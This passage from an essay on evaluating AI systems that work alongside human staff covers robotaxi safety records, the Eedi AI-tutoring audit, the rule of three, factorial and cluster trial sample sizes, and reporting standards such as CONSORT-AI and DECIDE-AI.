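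The human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has recently had trouble. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred the company's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo stressed that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a comparison of crashes. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its software over closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. A regulator can have good reason to act on such incidents even when the crash record is excellent.

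### Cars with a safety monitor aboard

Safety records are harder to interpret when someone in the car can intervene. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. In its letter to Markey, Tesla describes the service as fully autonomous since its launch. Tesla's remote staff can also take direct control of a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

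Unlike one of Waymo's agents, a monitor who watches the road can act in about a second, which makes it much harder to credit the software for avoiding crashes. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 50,000 miles, and monitors prevent nine out of ten of those crashes. The company will report one crash every 500,000 miles. If it removes the monitors and expects the same record, it will have ten times as many crashes as it planned for.

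Crashes that a human monitor prevents don't appear in any crash report. They may appear in the company's log of takeovers, but counting takeovers would exaggerate the danger, because a careful monitor often intervenes when no crash would have happened.

Engineers can use simulation to estimate what would have happened without a takeover. They take the recorded positions and speeds of everything around the car at the moment of the takeover, let the software continue driving in the simulation, and check whether the car hits anything. In 2020 Waymo published such an analysis of 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all with a trained driver at the wheel. The cars had 18 real collisions or minor contacts. The simulations predicted 29 more if the drivers had not taken over, so the ordinary crash record contained well under half of the total.

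The result depends on how the other people in the simulation behave. If simulated drivers brake faster than real ones, the software will look safer than it is. Even a rough estimate can be useful, though. If other drivers would have avoided half of Waymo's 29 simulated contacts, the total would still have been 32 or 33 instead of 18. The method is harder to apply to a tutoring service, because a model of a confused pupil's replies is much less reliable than a model of a moving car.

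### The search for errors in the Eedi trial

The audit in the first Eedi trial found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the researchers reported as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. A reader would naturally assume from this percentage that someone had checked every draft.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes an audit of the full set, but the procedure it outlines appears to search for harm and errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. An AI model first sorted these edits by purpose, and researchers and tutors checked its work. During this process, the tutors flagged anything harmful or wrong. All five errors were in drafts that tutors had changed.

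The appropriate error rate is therefore five in 926, or about one in 185 edited drafts. The rate among the 2,691 approved drafts is unknown. A tutor checked each of those before a pupil saw it, but the audit would have missed any mistakes the tutor overlooked. Those mistakes matter most because they would have reached pupils.

If the five errors that tutors caught were 90% of the total, tutors probably missed one at most. If they were 60%, tutors missed about three. Neither number is alarming for a seven-week trial, but the audit can't show which is closer to the truth.

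The count also depends on the definition of an error. About a third of the edits (roughly 310) improved a message's "factual or contextual clarity", yet the audit classed only five drafts as containing factual errors. In one of those five, the model asked a pupil whether the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Because the tutor changed only one character, the draft counts as approved in the trial's headline approval rate of 76.4%.

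### What zero incidents can rule out

Even a complete search that finds no harm leaves some uncertainty. If each message has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful messages among *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* cases with no incidents, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

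For 3,617 clean drafts, the upper limit is 3/3,617, or about one in 1,200. The true rate could be far lower, but more than 800 harmful messages in a million would also be consistent with the trial's result. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 messages with no harm.

The Eedi audit supports an even weaker conclusion. If researchers searched only the 926 edited drafts, the limit for drafts of that kind is about one in 310, and the rule doesn't apply to the approved drafts at all. Messages in the same conversation are also not independent, since a harmful exchange might arise only with a distressed pupil. The learning results cover just 467 supervised sessions with at most 74 pupils. Counting each session as one case gives a limit of about one in 156 sessions, and counting each pupil as one case gives about one in 25 pupils.

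The rule also helps in reading Waymo's results for individual cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area, because its cars had none there:

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | What zero crashes can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | A reduction of less than 70% |
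| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | A reduction of less than 16% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | A rate more than about 60% above the human one |

In Los Angeles, the absence of serious crashes is strong evidence that Waymo's service has fewer of them than human drivers do. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove, so Waymo's having none could easily be luck.

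## How to design a test that separates AI from staff

Evaluators can design a test to show what would happen with fewer staff, which a clean safety record doesn't show. They should first write down the exact claim, including the staffing level, and then choose the design that could prove it wrong with the fewest resources. Few claims need a trial of all four conditions.

### Writing the claim first

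*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a template for stating a trial's result. The template covers who took part, what task they did, what access to AI they had, how much the outcome changed, what the comparison group had, and how long the study lasted. According to the paper, a claim that can't be restated in this form usually goes beyond what the study supports.

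The template has no separate place for staffing, so evaluators of a hybrid system should add one. The invented maths company's claim that its AI tutor raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points would then become narrower: among 13-year-olds in the trial's schools, a year of AI-drafted hints, checked by experienced tutors with 20 pupils each, raised the pass rate on the final test by 20 points compared with normal lessons. Including the staffing makes it clear that the result may not hold for trainees with 200 pupils each.

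Once the claim is this specific, it is easier to see which design could test it:

| Claim | Least costly design |
|---|---|
| The whole service is better than normal lessons | Randomly offer the service to some classes |
| The AI helps tutors | Randomly give tutors the AI in some sessions, with equal time and training in the others |
| Tutors improve the AI's messages | Have blinded experts score stored drafts and final versions |
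| Routine drafts don't need checking | Randomly omit review in low-risk sessions |
| Each tutor can take twice as many pupils | Randomly vary the number of pupils per tutor |
| The AI adds more when tutors are present | Run a factorial trial |

### Factorial trials and their sample sizes

In a factorial trial of the invented service, researchers randomly decide whether each pupil gets the AI and, separately, whether each pupil gets a tutor. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to estimate the effect of one part in such a trial. The AI-alone effect compares pupils who have only the AI with pupils who have neither (54% against 50%). The added effect of the AI compares pupils who have both with pupils who have only a tutor (70% against 60%). The third estimate compares everyone who has the AI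 with everyone who doesn't (62% against 55%).

The last comparison is the most precise because it uses all the pupils. But it estimates the effect of the AI, 7 points, in a service where half the pupils have tutors, and nobody sells such a service. Kahan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state which comparison matters and always report the interaction and its precision. They advise against choosing the analysis based on a test for an interaction, because that can bias the result.

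*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why interactions are hard to measure. If a trial divides *N* people equally among the four conditions and scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average effect of the AI has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*. The interaction combines four separate averages, each from a quarter of the people, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√*N*.

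Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is as large as they assume. At the 5% significance level, this requires a true effect about 2.8 times its standard error. The sample sizes follow:

- To detect an average effect of 0.2 SD, a trial needs (2.8 × 2/0.2)² = 784 people.
- To detect an interaction of 0.2 SD, it needs (2.8 × 4/0.2)² = 3,136 people.
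- To detect an interaction of 0.1 SD, it needs (2.8 × 4/0.1)² = 12,544 people.

The blog post's factor of 16 comes from assuming that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. A trial with 784 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.1 SD. A significant estimate would on average be more than three times too large, because only an overestimate could reach significance in such a small trial.

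The same method gives very different sample sizes for different claims when applied to the pass rates in the invented service. About 180 pupils would be enough to detect the package effect of 20 points. Detecting the added effect of the AI (10 points) would take about 700, the AI-alone effect (4 points) about 4,900, and the interaction (6 points) about 8,300. A company may therefore test only its whole service to save money rather than to hide anything.

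A study needs fewer pupils to detect a very large interaction. If the AI raised scores by 0.4 SD with a tutor and did nothing without one, 784 pupils would be enough. If removing the tutors only weakened the AI's effect, the study would need many more. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes an effect that a two-group study can detect with 100 people. Showing that a second factor reduces this effect by 70% takes a four-group study with 800 people.

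*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI. At that level, detecting an average effect of 0.2 SD takes about 1,330 people instead of 784. The stricter level makes sense for a claim that could lead schools to dismiss their tutors, but it makes less sense for a small pilot that only has to show whether a larger trial is worthwhile.

### Assigning whole classes

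These sample sizes assume that researchers assign each pupil separately. In schools they often have to assign whole classes, because classmates share a teacher and can show each other the AI's hints. Classmates also tend to have similar scores, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 pupils from different classes.

To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pupils per class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If classes have 25 pupils and ρ is 10%, the multiplier is 3.4:

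| Effect to detect | Pupils, assigned individually | Pupils, assigned by class | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.2 SD | 784 | 2,666 | 107 |
| Interaction of 0.2 SD | 3,136 | 10,662 | 427 |
| Interaction of 0.1 SD | 12,544 | 42,650 | 1,706 |

The 10% is an assumption, so evaluators should estimate the real share from pupils' earlier scores. If it were 20%, the multiplier would be 5.8. Larger classes don't help much, since even with 50 pupils in each, the trial would need 93 classes to detect the average effect.

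Researchers can reduce these numbers by assigning tutors to whole classes and the AI to individual pupils within each class. They can then estimate the AI's effect and the interaction by comparing classmates, so about 3,000 pupils would again be enough to detect an interaction of 0.2 SD, provided that the AI's effect is similar in every class. Only the estimate of the tutors' effect would remain imprecise. This design fails if pupils with the AI pass its hints to classmates without it.

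Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores also reduces the number of pupils a trial needs. If pupils are assigned individually and their earlier scores explain half of the variation in outcome scores, the trial needs only about half as many pupils.

### Scoring stored drafts

Evaluators can learn a lot about the AI without letting it work alone. The company stores every draft before a tutor sees it, and experts score a shuffled mix of drafts and final versions without knowing which is which. If the final versions score higher, the tutors' edits improved the messages. The experts can also count the drafts that would have misled or harmed a pupil.

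A search for errors should include the drafts that tutors approved. The search in the first Eedi trial appears to have left these out. The researchers could have checked a random 900 of the 2,691 approved drafts. Three errors in that sample would have implied about nine among all the approved drafts.

For a random subset of messages, tutors could also write their own hint before seeing the AI's. The experts would then compare three versions: the AI's draft, the tutor's own hint and the edited draft. This would show whether the edited drafts are better than what the AI or the tutors produce alone, though it would take some extra tutor time.

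Researchers have used similar methods to study scientific writing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited abstracts written by people or by AI, and three reviewers judged each result. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that people made an average of 300 edits per abstract without improving its quality, so counting edits would have overstated their contribution.

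Experts can also score a tool's output before anyone relies on it. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes evaluation in "shadow mode", in which an AI system processes real cases but its output doesn't affect patients' care.

Scoring the AI's drafts can't show how a conversation would have continued without the tutor's changes, and it doesn't measure learning. Experts may prefer a clear explanation when a pupil would have learned more from an awkward question, and some pupils would notice a wrong hint and ignore it.

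### Why edited sessions look worse

Tutors step in most often when a pupil is struggling. A company that skips the experts and instead uses its existing logs of tutors' edits to compare the results of edited and unedited sessions can therefore get the wrong answer.

Suppose the invented service runs 1,000 sessions, of which 200 are hard. Editing raises the success rate in hard sessions from 40% to 50%, and tutors edit 80% of them. In the 800 easy sessions, 90% of pupils succeed whether or not a tutor edits anything, and tutors edit 10%:

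| | Success in edited sessions | Success in unedited sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 of 160 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 648 of 720 (90%) |
| All | 152 of 240 (63%) | 664 of 760 (87%) |

Tutors' editing helped in hard sessions and made no difference in easy ones, even though edited sessions succeeded 63% of the time and unedited ones 87%. A company that dismissed its tutors because of this 24-point gap would reduce the number of successful sessions from 816 to 800 in every 1,000.

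Comparing hard sessions only with other hard sessions would give the right answer here, but only because the example divides sessions neatly in two. A real tutor may notice from a pupil's tone that the pupil is about to give up, and the log may not show this. Among sessions that look equally hard in the log, tutors would still edit the ones most likely to fail.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the tutors contribute, because they edited 240 sessions but changed the outcome of only 16.

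### Randomly changing what staff do

Random assignment solves this problem because the tutor no longer chooses which sessions to edit. Where mistakes do little harm, such as in practice questions for pupils who are doing well, the company can randomly select some sessions in which pupils receive the drafts without review. It should randomize whole sessions rather than single messages, because a tutor's change to one message affects all the drafts after it. If tutors review 500 sessions and leave another 500 unreviewed, and about 90% of pupils succeed, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 percentage points either way.

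The software should still alert a tutor if a pupil writes something alarming, so the test measures the AI with emergency help rather than entirely alone. The result also applies only to low-risk sessions, and tutors may matter most in riskier ones. If pupils do equally well in reviewed and unreviewed sessions, the company has good evidence that it can stop checking routine hints, but no evidence that it can stop checking messages to distressed pupils.

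Many companies plan to have fewer staff per customer rather than remove them entirely. They can test this plan by varying the caseload. For example, each tutor could have 10 pupils at a time in some weeks and 20 or 40 in others, in random order. Because the same tutors work under every caseload, differences in skill between them can't explain the result. Unlike Eedi's simulation, this trial would also measure how well the pupils learned.

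Results with 10, 20 and 40 pupils don't reliably predict results with 200. Tutors may cope up to some point and then start approving everything. A short trial can also miss exhaustion, or extra effort that tutors can't keep up for a whole year. If a pupil's tutor has a different caseload each week, the year's final test can't show which caseload is best. To find that out, the company would have to keep each tutor's caseload the same all year and use more tutors.

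To measure how many mistakes tutors catch, the company can plant drafts with known errors and set the software to block any that a tutor approves. The planted errors have to be rare, or tutors will catch an unusually large share of them. They also have to resemble the AI's real errors, which may be subtler than the ones an evaluator would invent.

### Equal time and training

When researchers compare tutors with and without the AI, they should give both groups the same time and training. If only the tutors with the AI get a day's training in how to ask good questions, the training may explain any better results among their pupils. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's dangerous uses in chemistry and biology, suggests that training both groups in AI tools could avoid many such problems.

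*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot that also gives both groups equal time. Fifty students will review research by themselves, and the researchers will lock those reviews. Some students will then get AI feedback, while the others continue unaided for the same length of time. If the second group had no extra time, any improvement in the first group might come from having a second look rather than from the AI.

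However, requiring sessions of equal length can hide a benefit of the AI. If the AI lets a tutor finish a session in four minutes instead of five, a trial that makes everyone take five won't measure the saving. Researchers can instead fix the tutors' total hours and measure both how many pupils they help and how much those pupils learn. Giving all tutors the same training has a similar drawback, since a school that buys the software without the training may get a different result.

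### What to report

Researchers should report staff time per case, whichever design they choose. Two tutoring services might both reach a 70% pass rate, one with six minutes of staff time per session and the other with one minute. The total should include time spent by people who train users, fix devices and follow up with absentees, even if a school or charity employs these workers.

An intervention rate is useful only with a definition of who intervened, what counts as an intervention, and whether the rate is per message, session or mile. For example, in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members reviewed 507 findings that an AI agent had compiled about scholars' work. The study's "usable rate" is the share that both reviewers accepted or edited, because an edited finding still enters the record. That is a reasonable measure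 of whether the drafts are worth having, but it doesn't show how many would have been right without the reviewers. Separate rates for accepted, edited and rejected findings would measure both.

Readers also need to know how skilled the staff were and what training they had. Researchers should record the date of every change to the software, staffing or coaching, since a clinic network like Penda may rebuild its tool and start coaching its staff within weeks. The report should state who paid for the study, who supplied the staff, and who had the right to edit, delay or block publication.

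Health researchers already have checklists that cover much of this. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items on AI to CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials. DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, is for smaller and earlier studies in which an AI system advises clinicians.

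| What to report | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per case | No | No |
| How often staff depart from the AI's output | Partly: how the output contributed to decisions | Yes, with reasons |
| Staff skill and training | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to the AI during the study | Yes | Yes, with any change in outcomes |
| Funding and the funder's role | Yes | Yes |
| Right to block or delay publication | Not separately | Not separately |

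DECIDE-AI may lack an item on staff hours because it focuses on clinical results. Its developers dropped two items on health economics after many of the experts they consulted described economics as a separate kind of evaluation. That separation makes sense for a drug, because staff wages don't change how the drug works. But in a hybrid system, staff hours are part of the treatment, so a report that omits them doesn't fully describe what the researchers tested.

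A checklist also helps only if researchers follow it. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of medical trials. Only 23% fully reported the version of the AI, and 34% fully reported how people interacted with it. An earlier review of 65 AI trials, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, found that the median trial met 90% of CONSORT-AI's requirements. Both results can be true because a trial can meet most requirements and still omit the version. Ko and colleagues also counted an item as complete only if the report answered every part of it.

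Some of the gaps Ko and colleagues found are due to the checklist itself, which Liu's team wrote before chatbots were common. It has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. In a tutoring trial, those instructions may determine whether the AI asks questions or gives away answers.

### Interaction cards in mathematics

Mathematicians have a similar problem when AI contributes to a proof. In the Google DeepMind paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose "human-AI interaction cards". Each card lists in order what the people asked or did and what the AI produced, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. On one card, DeepMind's research system, Aletheia, supplies an outline with the crucial ideas for a proof, and two mathematicians then work out the details and find simpler arguments.

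A tutoring company could adapt these cards, which show far more than a statement that a team "used AI". It could publish each draft, the tutor's change and the pupil's reply for a random sample of sessions, after removing personal details. The sample has to be random because a company that picks its own examples will probably pick good ones.

A card can't show what would have happened without one of the contributors. Feng and colleagues also classify results as primarily human, collaborative or essentially autonomous. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea but the AI contributes no mathematics, they class the work as primarily human, even though it might not have happened without the AI. This may assign credit fairly, but it doesn't measure the AI's effect.

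Cards for successful proofs also leave out the work of finding them. In December 2025, Feng's team ran Aletheia on 700 problems from a list of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It returned 212 possible solutions, and human graders could reach a clear verdict on 200. Only 13 of those correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The paper reports this, but a card for one of the 13 would not include the hours people spent rejecting the rest.

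*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) recommends separate descriptions of how independently the AI worked and how carefully anyone verified the result. The same distinction is useful in tutoring, where an AI might write every message in a session while a tutor checks each one closely or hardly at all.

For tests of dangerous capabilities, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that AI developers publish scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. Companies that sell hybrid systems could publish the same three scores, along with the result of ordinary practice.

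### Objections to testing

Some of these designs are cheap, though a factorial trial may be too expensive to demand of every start-up. A website can choose at random which sessions staff review, and the company may already store its drafts. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised comparison with just five participants, who tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. Help from an AI agent significantly reduced the time they needed. However, the participants were also co-authors of the study and knew when they had the AI, and the trial was too small to show whether the benefit differed between fields.

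*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how AI helps people in a laboratory should describe in detail how people's behaviour changes, rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions help improve a product, and they might reveal, for example, that tutors approve drafts without reading them. But a school deciding whether to dismiss its tutors does need a yes-or-no answer, and a description can't show how far the pass rate would fall without them.

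Some people in these tests would get less help from staff, which raises an ethical objection. Where a mistake could cause serious harm, evaluators should score stored drafts or use simulations instead of randomly omitting staff review. In less risky cases, they can get consent, set a rule beforehand for stopping early and check results as they arrive. They should also consider what the company would do without a trial. If it already plans to double every tutor's caseload next year, doubling it for a random half of tutors first exposes fewer pupils to the risk and shows whether the change did harm.

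Companies also argue that staffing data are trade secrets. Staff hours per case may reveal something about a company's costs but little about how its model works. CONSORT-AI requires a company to state whether and how others can get access to its code, but not to publish it. If the staffing figures are too sensitive to publish, an outside auditor with the right to publish its conclusions could check them in confidence. A company that also refuses an audit can still sell its service, but it has no good basis for telling buyers that they will need few staff.

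The most difficult objection is that models change faster than researchers can finish a trial. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model's version during the study, so that everyone knows which model the result describes. But by the time the result appears, the company may be selling a much better model. Evaluators can partly address this by giving the new model the stored conversations and asking experts to score its drafts alongside the old ones. If the new drafts are clearly better, the old trial probably underestimates what the new model can do alone. The trial may still overestimate the safety of the whole service, because tutors may check a better model's drafts less carefully.

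A large service can keep its evidence current by running the trial permanently. Suppose it runs 100,000 sessions a year and randomly leaves the AI out of 5% of them, with tutors writing those hints themselves. Each quarter it could compare 1,250 sessions without the AI to 23,750 with it. The margin of error on the AI's added effect would be about three points, or somewhat more because the same pupils appear repeatedly. The comparison would become harder to interpret over the years, as tutors' own hints improved because they had learned from the AI's drafts or worsened because they had lost practice.
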